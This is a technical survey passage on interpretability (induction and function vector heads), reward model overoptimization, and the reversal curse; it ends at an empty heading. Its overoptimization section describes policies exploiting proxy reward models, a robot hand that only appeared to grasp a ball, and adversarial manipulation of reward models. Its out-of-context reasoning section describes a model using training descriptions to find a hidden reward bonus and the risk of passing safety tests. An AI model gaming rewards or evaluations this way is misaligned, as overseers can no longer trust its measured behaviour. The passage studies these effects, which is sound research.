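Todd et al. and Hendel et al. had independently found another mechanism for in-context learning. Some attention heads produce a function vector, which represents a task such as "give the capital". Adding this vector to a model's activations can make the model perform the task without any useful examples. *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (Yin and Steinhardt, 2025) compared these heads with induction heads in 12 models, from 70 million to 7 billion parameters.

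To score a head, they first averaged its output over many normal prompts for a task. They then shuffled the answers in the examples, so that Greece might go with Beijing, and inserted the average output in place of the head's own:

function vector score = P(correct answer, with the average inserted) − P(correct answer, without it)

For example, if the insertion raises the probability of "Cairo" from 0.05 to 0.25, the head scores 0.20 on that prompt.

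Few heads scored in the top 2% for both induction and function vectors, and seven of the models had none. But in most models, the top function vector heads ranked around the 90th to 95th percentile for induction, and the top induction heads ranked about as high for function vectors. Removing the best induction heads therefore also removes some heads that carry function vectors.

Yin and Steinhardt corrected for this by keeping the top function vector heads in place when they removed induction heads, and vice versa. In models above 1 billion parameters, removing induction heads then harmed few-shot accuracy no more than removing random heads, while removing function vector heads still harmed it substantially. The two kinds mattered about equally in the smallest model, so results from small models are a poor guide to large ones on this question.

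The results were different for the token-loss difference, the measure Olsson and colleagues had used. In models above 345 million parameters, removing induction heads reduced this difference more than removing function vector heads did, although the gap narrowed as models grew. Much of the disagreement between the studies therefore comes from using one name for two abilities. Steinhardt had also helped to explain grokking, so this correction came partly from within safety research.

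Yin and Steinhardt also followed the heads through training in the Pythia models. Induction heads appeared at about step 1,000 of 143,000, and function vector heads at about step 16,000. Many function vector heads had high induction scores early in training that later fell, while no head changed in the other direction. They speculate that learning induction helps models learn the more complex function vector mechanism. Few-shot accuracy began to rise at about the time induction heads appeared, which supports this idea. But some function vector heads never had high induction scores, so not all of them develop this way.

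### Training without an incentive to copy

Testing whether few-shot learning needs induction heads to form first requires intervening during training. In *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying*, Şahin, Feucht and colleagues (2025) trained a 1-billion-parameter model with a method called HAPAX, which ignores the loss on any token that the model could predict by continuing an earlier pair. If "the Dursleys" has already appeared, for example, the model gets no training signal for predicting "Dursleys" after the next "the". This removed 31.7% of the tokens from the loss, which helps explain why learning to copy causes such a visible drop in loss during ordinary training.

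The method suppressed copying as intended. After 5,000 steps, a normal model continued random repeated sequences with 93.7% accuracy, compared with 13.3% for the HAPAX model. A model that ignored the same number of randomly chosen tokens still reached 93.5%, so the reduced training signal did not cause the drop.

The HAPAX model was still capable of few-shot learning. On 34 tasks that call for more than copying, it averaged 19.5%, compared with 20.6% for the normal model. When Şahin and colleagues counted only prompts whose examples didn't contain the right answer, the HAPAX model did better, at 22.1% against 15.1%. Few-shot learning appeared at similar times in both models, although the HAPAX model never went through the sudden change.

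The token-loss difference mostly measured copying, which made it a misleading measure of learning from context. It rose sharply in the normal model and got worse in the HAPAX model, which suggested that only the normal model had learned from context. But for tokens that copying could not predict, the two models did not differ significantly, and neither showed a sudden change.

These results weaken the idea that induction heads are a necessary step but do not rule it out. The HAPAX model still had some induction heads, though fewer and weaker ones, and these may have been enough. The main comparison also used one training run per method.

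### More induction activity, less reliance

In *Induction Signatures Are Not Enough*, Sabry and Belz (2025) tried the opposite intervention, adding text that should encourage induction heads. They mixed sequences of 20 random tokens, each repeated once, into the training data. They compared this with training on natural text alone, using the same amount of compute, in models of 0.13, 0.5 and 1 billion parameters.

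The added sequences did not reliably improve few-shot learning, and the 1-billion-parameter model did best on simple function tasks when it trained only on natural text. Sabry and Belz then removed the top 2% of induction heads in each layer. The figures are relative changes in average accuracy on the function tasks.

| Parameters | Natural text only | With repeated sequences |
|---|---|---|
| 0.13 billion | −22.6% | −4.9% |
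| 0.5 billion | −14.6% | −10.3% |
| 1 billion | −19.5% | −14.5% |

At every size, the models trained with the added sequences relied less on their top induction heads. Sabry and Belz suggest that the extra training created several heads that could replace one another. A high induction score therefore shows that a head can continue a pattern, but the model may not need that head.

Sabry and Belz conclude that the added sequences reliably increase induction activity, but at 1 billion parameters the model trained on natural text had more induction heads, and its induction scores peaked in earlier layers. The ablation results are also noisy, since removing random heads from the smallest natural-text model raised its accuracy by 17%.

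The drops in the table don't necessarily contradict Yin and Steinhardt's finding that few-shot learning hardly needs induction heads, because Sabry and Belz used fairly small models and did not keep function vector heads in place during their ablations. Some of their tasks also required the model to choose an item from the prompt, which a copying head can help with.

### Later tokens in grown and looped models

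The balance between the two kinds of head also depends on the architecture. In *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models*, Kapl, Maile and colleagues (2026) compared three models based on a 3-billion-parameter design. One was an ordinary 36-layer model. A "grown" model started with four layers and reached 36 by repeatedly copying blocks of layers during training. A "looped" model ran one block of layers twice each time it processed a text.

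Growing a model also gave it more induction heads. Ten of the twelve strongest in the grown model descended from two heads in the original four layers. When Kapl and colleagues ablated 9% of the heads, induction heads mattered more than function vector heads for predicting later tokens in the grown and looped models, but less in the ordinary model. Function vector heads mattered more for few-shot learning in all three models.

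Even in the ordinary model, though, removing induction heads reduced the token-loss difference more than removing function vector heads did. This is consistent with the result for later tokens, because the difference is the loss at an early token minus the loss at a later one. Suppose that removing function vector heads adds 0.3 nats to the loss at both token 50 and token 500. The difference stays the same, even though the model predicts both tokens worse. If removing induction heads adds 0.05 nats at token 50 and 0.20 at token 500, the difference falls by 0.15 nats, although the total harm is smaller. Kapl and colleagues saw roughly this pattern. The harm from removing function vector heads levelled off after the early tokens, while the harm from removing induction heads kept growing. The token-loss difference can therefore make function vector heads look unimportant.

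### Which version of the claim survives

The claim that induction heads continue repeated patterns has held up well in larger models. Bajaj and colleagues gave models of 7 to 9 billion parameters 500 random words and then repeated one of them. Several of the models gave the highest probability to the word that had originally followed it. In one version of Qwen2.5, the probability of that word fell from 0.42% with the top induction head removed to 0.02% with the top 100 removed. Removing random heads usually raised it. Llama 3.1 showed little of this tendency even with no heads removed, so models differ in how readily they continue a pattern without being asked.

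Induction heads can also use more context than the basic circuit does. *A Circuit for Predicting Hierarchical Structure In-Context in Large Language Models* (Saanum, Demircan et al., 2025) tested sequences in which the same token had different successors in different blocks. Similarly, a model reading a text that mentions both San Antonio and San Francisco has to predict which name follows the next "San". Some induction heads in later layers learned to attend to the successor from the right block. Without their induction heads, models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters predicted these sequences no better than chance, and a 3-billion-parameter model did much worse.

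Continuing repeated patterns also depends on components other than induction heads. *Reading Without a Reader* (2026) removed the strongest induction head from each of eight small models. This clearly impaired copying in some of them but had only a weak effect in the GPT-2 family. Removing the MLP in the same layer did at least as much harm.

The original claim does not hold for few-shot learning in larger models, where function vector heads matter more than induction heads. A model with much weaker induction heads can still learn abstract tasks from examples. Induction heads may still help with tasks whose answers are in the prompt. It is unclear whether they help function vector heads develop.

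The broadest claim is that induction heads produce most in-context learning of every kind. It has strong support only in small attention-only models, and only when in-context learning is measured by the token-loss difference. Olsson and colleagues described their evidence for large models as correlational and warned that other heads might form at the same time as induction heads. Later work supports that caution, although function vector heads mostly form after the sudden change.

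## Reward model overoptimization: how far a learned reward can be trusted

Nobody can write a formula for a helpful answer, so developers train language models to score well with a reward model instead. The scores may stop tracking real quality once they become the target, an effect known as Goodhart's law. Gao and colleagues measured how much a developer can optimize for the scores before that happens.

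### Learning from human comparisons

*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) used this approach to train simulated robots and programs that play Atari games. People repeatedly chose the better of two short stretches of behaviour. They gave feedback on less than 1% of the program's interactions with its environment, and about an hour of their time was enough to teach it complex new behaviours. Paul Christiano and his co-author Dario Amodei had also worked on the 2016 safety agenda.

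Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, applied the method to language models that summarise Reddit posts. They trained a reward model on labellers' choices between pairs of summaries. If a labeller prefers summary A to summary B, the loss is

loss = −log σ(r(A) − r(B))

where r is the reward model's score and σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)) turns the difference into a probability. If A scores 2 points more than B, the reward model gives A a probability of 0.88 of being the preferred one, and the loss is 0.13. If B scores 2 points more, the loss is 2.13. A reinforcement learning algorithm then has the language model, called the policy, write many summaries and makes the high-scoring ones more likely.

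Stiennon and colleagues were motivated partly by long-term concerns about misalignment. People can easily spot a made-up fact in a summary, but the mistakes of more powerful systems may be subtler and more dangerous. They also observed overoptimization in human judgments. They trained several policies against an early reward model, optimizing some much more strongly than others, and had labellers compare the policies' summaries with human-written ones. Light optimization improved the summaries, but further optimization made them worse, and eventually the labellers tended to dislike the summaries that the reward model scored highly.

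### Best-of-n sampling and KL divergence

A developer can also use a reward model without training the policy further. In best-of-n sampling, the policy generates n answers and the developer keeps the one that the reward model scores highest. Increasing n optimizes more strongly for the reward model's score.

To compare amounts of optimization, researchers measure how far the new policy has moved from the original one. The usual measure is the KL divergence:

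KL = average over the new policy's answers of log(P_new / P_old)

Suppose a policy drops nine tenths of its answers (by probability) and makes each of the rest ten times as likely. The KL divergence is log 10, or 2.30 nats. For best-of-n sampling it depends only on n:

KL = log n − (n − 1)/n

To see why, rank all possible answers from worst to best on a scale u from 0 to 1. An answer from the original policy is equally likely to fall anywhere on this scale, so its density is 1. All n samples fall below u with probability uⁿ, so the best sample has density n · u^(n−1), which is also the ratio P_new/P_old. The average logarithm of that ratio is log n plus (n − 1) times the average of log u, which is −1/n for the best of n samples. Taking the best of 2 answers gives a KL divergence of 0.19 nats, and taking the best of 1,000 gives 5.9.

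*Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) proves that this formula is an upper bound. The bound is nearly exact when the n samples are unlikely to repeat an answer, as is usual for long texts. But if a model has only two equally likely answers, the KL divergence cannot exceed log 2, or 0.69 nats, while the formula grows without limit as n increases.

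### A gold model in place of people

Fitting a curve to overoptimization takes many human judgements, because the effects are small and must be measured at many points. Gao and colleagues instead used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of people. Its score, called the gold reward, stood for what people want. This gold model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, marking the higher-scoring answer in each pair as preferred. The researchers kept 10% of the pairs for testing and used the rest to train proxy reward models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. They then optimized a policy with 1.2 billion parameters against each proxy and tracked both scores, shifting each so that the original policy scored zero.

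The proxy scores kept rising, while the gold reward rose and then fell. One prompt was the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" Out of 10 answers, the one that a 12-million-parameter proxy scored highest was "A sponge", with a proxy score of 0.23 and a gold score of 0.48. Out of 100 answers, it was a sentence about tornadoes, with a proxy score of 0.90 and a gold score of −0.34.

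Results for single prompts are erratic, but averages over many prompts followed two simple formulas. With d for the square root of the KL divergence, the gold reward was

R = d(α − βd) for best-of-n sampling

R = d(α − β log d) for reinforcement learning

The coefficient α sets how fast the gold reward rises, and β sets how strongly the curve bends down. Larger proxies had smaller β. Both coefficients changed smoothly with proxy size, so the researchers could predict the highest gold reward attainable with a proxy of a given size.

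Gao and colleagues found both formulas by trying different forms on their data, so a good fit to that data is weaker evidence than it looks. The evidence for the best-of-n formula is stronger, because they chose it when they had data only up to n = 1,000 (about 6 nats) and it then correctly predicted the results up to n = 60,000 (about 10 nats). They did not test the reinforcement learning formula this way, and it cannot be right near d = 0, where its slope is infinite.

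### Where the gold reward peaks

The following numbers are purely illustrative. Let α = 1 and β = 0.2 in the best-of-n formula. The slope of the curve is α − 2βd, which is zero at

d = α/(2β) = 2.5

This is a KL divergence of 6.25 nats. Setting log n − (n − 1)/n equal to 6.25 gives an n of about 1,400.

| Answers sampled (n) | KL divergence (nats) | d | Gold reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.40 | 1.18 | 0.90 |
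| 100 | 3.62 | 1.90 | 1.18 |
| 1,400 | 6.25 | 2.50 | 1.25 |
| 60,000 | 10.00 | 3.16 | 1.16 |

Most of the benefit comes from the first hundred samples, and the gold reward falls slowly after its peak. It would return to zero only at d = 5, which takes about 200 billion samples. The peak gold reward is α²/(4β), and halving β doubles both this reward and the distance at which it occurs.

For reinforcement learning, the slope is α − β log d − β. It is zero when log d = α/β − 1, so the peak is at

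d = e^(α/β − 1)

and its height is β · d. With α = 1 and β = 0.4, the peak is at d = 4.48, or about 20 nats, and the gold reward there is 1.79. The position of this peak is very sensitive to the coefficients. Raising β from 0.4 to 0.5 moves it from 20 nats to 7.4, so a small error in the fit can produce a large error in the estimate of how much optimization is safe.

KL divergence also grows at very different rates under the two methods. Reaching 20 nats by best-of-n sampling would take more than a billion samples, whereas in reinforcement learning the divergence grows roughly with the square of the number of training steps. Gao and colleagues found that reinforcement learning needed far more KL divergence than best-of-n sampling, both to raise the gold reward and to lower it. They concluded that KL divergence is a useful measure within one method but not for comparing methods. When they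 plotted gold reward against proxy score instead, the two methods looked much more alike.

### Data, policy size and the KL penalty

Proxies of every size predicted the gold model's choices little better than chance when trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons. Beyond that, more comparisons produced better proxies. Using four times as many comparisons improved the proxies, but training four times on the same comparisons did not.

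Gao and colleagues compared only two policy sizes, 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters, and found that size had little effect on overoptimization. Both policies reached their highest gold reward at almost the same KL divergence, and the gap between proxy and gold scores was nearly the same for both. This is surprising because a more capable policy might be better at finding the proxy's mistakes. The larger policy gained less from optimization because it started out better.

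Developers commonly try to prevent overoptimization with a KL penalty, which lowers the reward for answers that the original policy would have been unlikely to give:

reward = r(answer) − c · log(P_new / P_old)

The KL penalty is meant to keep the policy close to the kind of text the reward model was trained on. In the experiments of Gao and colleagues, the penalty raised the proxy score at a given KL divergence but made no difference to the gold reward. Stopping an unpenalised run at the KL divergence where the penalised run settled would have given the same gold reward. The researchers warned that this result might depend on their training settings, and in an online forum discussion of the work they said they were less confident in it than in their other results.

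### Why noise alone cannot make the reward fall

The simplest form of Goodhart's law, regressional Goodhart, comes from noise. Suppose that the proxy score is the gold reward plus an independent random error, that both follow normal distributions, and that both average zero. For answers with a given proxy score,

expected gold reward = proxy score · Var(gold) / (Var(gold) + Var(error))

If the two variances are equal, an answer with a proxy score of 4 has an expected gold reward of 2, and one with a proxy score of 6 has an expected gold reward of 3. The gold reward is lower than the proxy score because selecting for high scores partly selects for errors that raise the score. But the expected gold reward still rises with the proxy score, however far the optimization goes. It would fall only if the errors were of a different kind or another mechanism were involved.

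Gao and colleagues think the main cause of the fall is extremal Goodhart, in which a relationship that holds in the training data fails outside it. For example, longer answers may be better throughout the training data, and the proxy may learn that longer is always better. The policy then writes answers longer than any in that data, and their quality drops. The researchers had seen policies write very long answers when people would have preferred short ones. The reward models of Stiennon and colleagues had a similar bias. When labellers had improved a summary by shortening it, other people preferred the improved version 76% of the time, but a 6.7-billion-parameter reward model preferred it only 63% of the time.

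On this reading, regressional Goodhart reduces α and extremal Goodhart mostly determines β. In the forum discussion, one commenter doubted that the effects separate so neatly, and the person who replied conceded that only part of regressional Goodhart can be isolated. The laws also don't cover adversarial Goodhart, in which a policy deliberately manipulates its reward model. Gao and colleagues thought their models were too weak to do this and warned that the laws might break down for models that can.

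If extremal Goodhart causes the fall, fresh data should help. A developer can collect new comparisons on the policy's latest answers, retrain the reward model, and repeat. If the coefficients stay the same and the distances covered in each round add up, splitting a run into k rounds raises the final gold reward by β · d · log k. In the illustrative case with a peak of 1.79, four rounds covering the same total distance would add about 2.5. Gao and colleagues did not test this calculation experimentally, and it cannot hold for arbitrarily many rounds.

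### The same curve without a reward model

Some newer methods, such as direct preference optimization (DPO), train the policy directly on the comparisons instead of using a separate reward model. They raise the probability of preferred answers relative to rejected ones. Because there is no learned score to exploit, one might expect these methods to avoid overoptimization.

Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) found in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* that overoptimization also occurs in methods that train a model on preference data without a separate reward model. They used three such methods to train models of 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts, at seven strengths of regularisation. Their gold reward was the share of summaries that GPT-4 preferred to those in the dataset. This share rose and then fell as the KL divergence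 from the starting model grew. When regularisation was weak, the models often did best after only a quarter of the training data. The smallest model began to deteriorate almost at once, while the largest showed little or no decline with one of the three methods.

The 2022 formula for reinforcement learning fitted these results well, but so did a quadratic in d, which is essentially the formula for best-of-n sampling. The study is therefore stronger evidence for the general shape of the curve than for either formula.

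Rafailov and colleagues attribute the problem to how little the comparisons constrain the model. Suppose a prompt has three possible answers, and the data contain one judgement that the first is better than the second and one that the second is better than the first. The training loss is lowest when the probabilities of those two answers have changed by the same factor. If they started out equally likely, the model can achieve this by giving them 50% each, or by giving them 1% each and 98% to the third answer, which nobody judged. Real datasets cover a tiny fraction of possible answers, so training can shift probability to answers that no comparison supports.

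### How much more preference data can achieve

Gao and colleagues could not find a clean law for the amount of preference data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, propose one. With M comparisons and a limit of K nats on the KL divergence, the achievable gain in gold reward grows as

√min(log M, K)

They prove this for a simplified model in which each possible response has a gold reward drawn from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. Each response suits a given prompt with probability p. The developer sees M comparisons, which someone chose without knowing the prompt or the rewards, and then picks a response. The average gain over the original policy is at most

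σ · √(2 · min(K, log(1 + 2pM)))

The first of the proof's two parts bounds the gain in terms of K. The original policy picks responses without any information about their rewards, so its reward is an ordinary draw from the normal distribution. A standard inequality from information theory then bounds the gain of any policy within K nats of it by K/t + tσ²/2, for every positive t. This bound is smallest at t = √(2K)/σ, where it equals σ√(2K).

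The second part limits the gain in terms of M. The comparisons involve at most 2M different responses, and on average at most 2pM of these suit the prompt. The data contain no information about other responses, so the developer can expect only an average reward from them. No method can therefore do better than picking the best of the suitable responses in the data. The highest of N draws from a normal distribution exceeds the mean by at most σ√(2 log N) on average.

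Aouad and colleagues also show that a developer can come close to this limit. The developer first ranks about √(2M) responses by comparing every pair. When a prompt arrives, the developer picks about e^K of the suitable responses at random and chooses the highest-ranked, which uses at most K nats. For large M and K, the gain is within a factor of about √2 of the limit, because the logarithm of √M is half the logarithm of M. Random mistakes in the labels do not change the form of the law, because the developer can rank each response by the share of its comparisons that it wins, and the mistakes average out with enough comparisons.

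If the law is right, the gain grows slowly with more data. Ignoring constants, doubling the gain requires quadrupling log M, for example by going from 1,000 comparisons to a trillion. The law also suggests that K, which measures how far to optimize, should grow in step with log M.

The theorem's ideal proxy scores each response by its expected gold reward given the comparisons. Optimizing that score harder never lowers the expected gold reward, and the gain eventually levels off. The theorem therefore does not explain why the gold reward falls. The fall must come from proxies that estimate the gold reward less accurately than the comparisons allow.

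To test the law, Aouad and colleagues used a gold model with 70 billion parameters and proxies with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion. They varied M from 600 to 300,000 and recorded the highest gold reward that best-of-n sampling reached with each proxy. For the smallest proxy, each formula explained the following share of the variation.

| Gain grows with | Labels without noise | Labels with noise |
|---|---|---|
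| √(log M) | 99.2% | 95.1% |
| log M | 99.0% | 95.4% |
| √M | 80.3% | 77.5% |
| M | 57.1% | 53.7% |

The experiment rules out the two fast-growing formulas, but the top two fit this proxy almost equally well. For the larger proxies, √(log M) usually fitted slightly better than log M. The main reason to prefer √(log M) is the proof, which assumes normally distributed rewards, but the gold scores were somewhat skewed for the four prompts the researchers examined. They increased M by adding new prompts, with 300 comparisons for each, so the results may not apply to collecting more comparisons on the same prompts. They also did not train any policies by reinforcement learning.

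### Reward models that write out their reasoning

The reward models discussed so far produce a single number. A generative reward model is a language model that reads two answers and writes a verdict, sometimes after writing out its reasoning. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (Raychev, Lile and Rafailov, 2026) tested whether more accurate generative reward models also train better policies. The task was short stories, which no program can check for correctness. The gold model had 32 billion parameters and learned from votes on Reddit stories.

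Judges that reasoned before giving a verdict agreed with the gold model more often on a fixed set of stories. But when the researchers used the judges to train policies, those that gave only a verdict led to a higher peak gold rating in seven of eight comparisons. The average lead was 126 Elo points, which corresponds to winning about 67% of the time. Even within one judge's training, the most accurate version did not produce the best policy. A version that agreed with the gold model 79.2% of the time produced a better policy than a later version that agreed 82.3% of the time.

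In one run, overoptimization was clear between steps 320 and 460, when the policy's rating from its own reasoning judge rose from 1,808 to 1,972 while its gold rating fell from 803 to 501. Larger policies also peaked sooner with a reasoning judge, at about step 130 for 8 billion parameters and about step 320 for 4 billion. Gao and colleagues did not find this effect. Their larger policy peaked at almost the same KL divergence as the smaller one, and its KL divergence grew less in the same number of steps. The reason for the difference is unclear because the two studies used different tasks, reward models and training methods.

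The study does not show that reasoning makes a judge worse, because the two kinds of judge also differed in their training. The gold model gave verdicts without reasoning, so it may have favoured policies trained with similar judges. A different language model compared 80 pairs of stories from the two kinds of policy and chose the one from the policy trained with a verdict-only judge in 42 pairs, close to an even split.

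### Whether a gold model can stand in for people

Nearly all studies of overoptimization use a gold model. According to *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025), they do so because human evaluation is expensive and too slow to provide scores during training. Researchers usually make the gold model much larger than the proxies. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) says this size difference is meant to reflect the fact that human preferences are too complex for a finite network to capture.

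Stiennon and colleagues had already seen quality rise and then fall with human labellers, so the general shape of the curve does not depend on this substitution, though the details may well. In the most direct comparison, Dubois, Li and colleagues (2023), in *AlpacaFarm*, trained policies on three sources of preferences. With human labels, quality rose and then fell. With labels from a single GPT-4 prompt, they saw no fall, even though GPT-4 agreed with the majority of human labellers about as often as another person did. The fall returned when they used 13 different simulated labellers and flipped a quarter of the labels at random.

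People disagree with each other and with themselves, and this inconsistency seems to make reward models easier to exploit. Gao and colleagues' gold model was perfectly consistent, so overoptimization may begin sooner with human labels than it does in their curves. But inconsistency can't be the only cause, because their policies overoptimized without it.

A gold model can also make mistakes that people don't. In the riddle about holes and water, the best of 30,000 answers was about a pothole, and the gold model scored it at 0.55, higher than the sponge answer. In one of Raychev and colleagues' settings, the gold model gave high ratings to a policy that began 94% of its stories with the same line. If the gold model and the proxies share such errors, a policy can exploit them without lowering the measured reward.

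Even perfect human labels would leave a gap between labels and intentions, because people judge what they can see. Gao and colleagues mention a robotic hand, trained on human feedback, that learned to appear to grasp a ball without actually grasping it. Their experiments cannot detect this kind of failure because they define the gold model's score as what people want. According to leogao's summary, this gap plausibly contains most of the difficulty of giving an AI system the right goal.

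## The reversal curse and reasoning from facts seen only in training

A model that has read about a safety test in its training data might pass the test on its first attempt. This would require out-of-context reasoning, which means using facts from training that are absent from the prompt. Berglund and colleagues tested this ability in *Taken out of context*. They had the models answer without writing out their reasoning, because human overseers could read any written reasoning and spot the risk.

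### Seven invented chatbots

Berglund and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3 and LLaMA-1 models on descriptions of seven fictitious chatbots, with no examples of the chatbots' replies. One description was "The Pangolin chatbot answers in German", and another was of a chatbot called Aardvark that gives the international calling code of any country. The researchers then asked each model how Pangolin would answer a question such as "What's the weather like today?"

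Repeating each description 300 times did not work. The largest GPT-3 model scored at most 6%, compared with 2% before fine-tuning, and the researchers attributed the difference to noise. The same model scored 17% when trained instead on 300 paraphrases of each description, such as "Want German? Talk to Pangolin". Accuracy rose with model size in both model families, partly because larger models are better at the tasks even when the prompt describes them. The smallest models could recall the descriptions when asked new questions, but had more trouble acting on them.

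In a harder version, the prompt named only the company that made the chatbot, so the model had to combine two facts from separate documents. The best model scored 9%.

The last experiment came closest to the original worry. A 7-billion-parameter model wrote film reviews as Pangolin and received a reward of up to 1 for positive sentiment, plus 10 if the review was in German. The prompt was in English and did not mention German. Models trained on descriptions of Pangolin found the bonus and ended with an average reward of 9.16, while the others never found it and levelled off at 0.94. A description in the training data can therefore lead a model to a flaw in its scoring that it would not otherwise find. But this was a toy case, and the model did not have to recognise that it was being tested.

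### "A is B" without "B is A"

During this work, the researchers noticed that training a model on "Johann Xavier Smith was the mayor of Icardsville in 2014" did not make it more likely to complete "The mayor of Icardsville in 2014 was called" with his name. Berglund and colleagues studied this failure in *The Reversal Curse*.

They fine-tuned GPT-3 on facts about invented people, such as "Daphne Barrington is the director of 'A Journey Through Time'". Thirty facts always appeared with the name first, and thirty with the description first. Another thirty appeared in both orders, to show the model that such facts can be reversed. Each fact had 30 paraphrases. These are the results for the largest model.

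| Order in training | Question in the same order | Question in the reverse order |
|---|---|---|
| Name, then description | 50.0% | 0.0% |
| Description, then name | 96.7% | 0.1% |

A model with zero accuracy could still have learned partially, so the researchers also compared the probability it gave the correct name with the probability it gave a random name from the data. They found no significant difference in any of 12 runs across four model sizes. Training on a dataset about ten times as large did not help either.

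The models could reverse a fact when the statement was in the prompt. Given three worked examples, GPT-3 models of every size did this with at least 96% accuracy. They failed when the fact to be reversed had to come from their weights.

To test real facts, the researchers asked GPT-4 for the parents of 1,000 celebrities. It named the parent 79% of the time, which gave 1,573 pairs of parent and child. When given the parent from each of these pairs and asked for the child, it answered correctly only 33% of the time. For example, it named Mary Lee Pfeiffer as Tom Cruise's mother but could not name Mary Lee Pfeiffer's son. GPT-4 had already got all of these pairs right in the other direction, so the gap is larger than the two percentages suggest. Nobody outside OpenAI knew what GPT-4 had trained on, and fine-tuning may also have taught it to avoid questions about private individuals. Llama-1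 models without that kind of fine-tuning showed a similar gap.

Zeyuan Allen-Zhu and Yuanzhi Li independently reported the same effect a few days later in models trained from scratch. Roger Grosse and others also found it independently when they estimated how much individual training documents affect a model's answers. Documents with the two names in the reverse order had far less influence.

### Why the reverse entry stays at zero

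A simple language model shows how this can happen. It has one table of scores, with a column for each name it reads and a row for each name it might predict next. It trains on two facts, "Alice → Bob" and "Carol → Dan", where the arrow means "has the husband". All scores start at zero, so every name starts with a probability of 0.25.

A training step on "Alice → Bob" changes only the scores in Alice's column. If p is a name's current probability and η is the step size, the score for Bob rises by η(1 − p) and every other score in the column falls by η · p. With η = 1, one step on each fact gives this table.

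| Predicted name | After Alice | After Carol | After Bob | After Dan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alice | −0.25 | −0.25 | 0 | 0 |
| Carol | −0.25 | −0.25 | 0 | 0 |
| Bob | 0.75 | −0.25 | 0 | 0 |
| Dan | −0.25 | 0.75 | 0 | 0 |

The lower-left block now contains both facts. The upper-right block, where "Bob → Alice" belongs, is still zero because training never required a prediction from Bob or Dan. With more training, the probability of Bob after Alice approaches 1, while the probability of Alice after Bob stays at 0.25. Jeon, Shin and colleagues prove this for this kind of model in *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (2026), building on a 2024 result by Hanlin Zhu and others.

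A large model stores facts in a more complicated way, but Berglund and colleagues suggest a similar cause. Training on "A is B" may add information about B to the model's representation of A. The gradient depends only on predicting B from A, so it need not add information about A to the representation of B.

### The identity bridge

Ma, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge*, propose fixing the reversal curse by adding training sentences that seem to contain no information, such as "The name of Alice is Alice", without adding any reversed facts.

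Their theory covers a one-layer transformer that pays equal attention to the name and the relation, and represents "husband" and "wife" by opposite vectors. Its score table is the product of two trained matrices. Gradient descent on such a product favours tables with a small nuclear norm, which is the sum of a matrix's singular values. Suppose there are at least two couples and the table with the smallest norm is unique. After training on forward facts alone, every reverse question satisfies

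score(correct wife) − score(any other wife) = 0

so the model can only guess. Once the identity sentences are in the training data, the correct answer scores higher than every other name.

A simplified case with one couple and no relation words shows why. The forward fact and the two identity facts require three of the four scores to be 1, but training does not constrain the fourth, the reverse score x.

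| Predicted name | After Alice | After Bob |
|---|---|---|
| Alice | 1 | x |
| Bob | 1 | 1 |

For a two-by-two matrix, the square of the nuclear norm is the sum of the squared entries plus twice the absolute value of the determinant, which here is

3 + x² + 2|1 − x|

The norm is about 2.24 at x = 0 and falls to its minimum of 2 at x = 1, so the preference for a small norm raises the reverse score to 1. Without the identity facts, only the forward score has to be 1, and the norm is smallest when the other three are zero. The single table in the previous example has no such preference, and training it on "Bob → Bob" would lower the scores of Alice and Carol equally.

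The repair only partly worked in a pretrained model. Ma and colleagues fine-tuned a 1-billion-parameter Llama model on 100 random pairs of names. It answered about 50% of reverse questions correctly, compared with almost none after training on forward facts alone. The plain sentences from the theorem failed completely. The repair required sentences like "The wife of Alice's husband is Alice", along with six copies of each forward fact. These sentences already give Alice as the answer to a question about a wife, so they are closer to reversed data than the word "identity" suggests.

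The model also tended to learn a shortcut and answer that the wife of Bob is Bob. Accuracy was nearly 100% when each name was a one-token number, but only 10% for names of three tokens. Accuracy also depended on weight decay, rising from 12% at a strength of 0.15 to 55% at 0.30 and falling to 33% at 0.45.

### Names and word order

Wang and Sun (2025), in *Is the Reversal Curse a Binding Problem?*, argue that transformers have trouble binding, or connecting, different representations of the same thing. They first removed names and gave every person and relation its own vector. They then trained ordinary transformers on many facts in both directions and on others in only one. On the reverse facts left out of training, the models had a mean reciprocal rank between 0.81 and 0.98, where 1 means the correct answer always comes first and 0.5 is the score if it always comes second. Left-to-right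 prediction therefore does not by itself stop a transformer from learning to reverse facts.

Wang and Sun suggest two ways in which names cause trouble. A model represents a person in its early layers when it reads the name and in its late layers when it predicts the name, and it may not connect the two. People with similar names also activate some of the same neurons. If α and β are the activations for two people in the same training step, the first person's representation a changes by

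Δa = −η‖α‖² · ∂L/∂a − η(α · β) · ∂L/∂b

where L is the loss and b is the other person's representation. The last term is a change intended for the other person, and it grows with the overlap between α and β. Wang and Sun also built a model that predicts representations of concepts instead of tokens. It could reverse facts, but did worse as more people shared a first or last name. The design also requires knowing in advance where in the network the concepts are represented.

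Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Memorization, Emergence, and Explaining Reversal Failures*, tested whether models misunderstand inverse relations or only struggle with word order. After "A is the father of B", the question "Who is the son of A?" requires the inverse relation but keeps A before B. "Who is the father of B?" keeps the relation but reverses the order. Small models trained from scratch on invented families scored over 95% on the inverse relation in the best settings, but did far worse when the order was reversed. The same gap appeared for symmetric relations such as friendship. When the training data gave people's jobs in both orders, the gap almost disappeared.

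Zhu and colleagues conclude that order bias is the cause, which fits their results. But their models had also seen many other families described in both directions, and that kind of evidence was enough for Wang and Sun's models without names to learn the general rule. Binding may explain why the models with names did not learn it. The two studies used different data and training methods, so the comparison is only suggestive.

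### Models that fill in blanks

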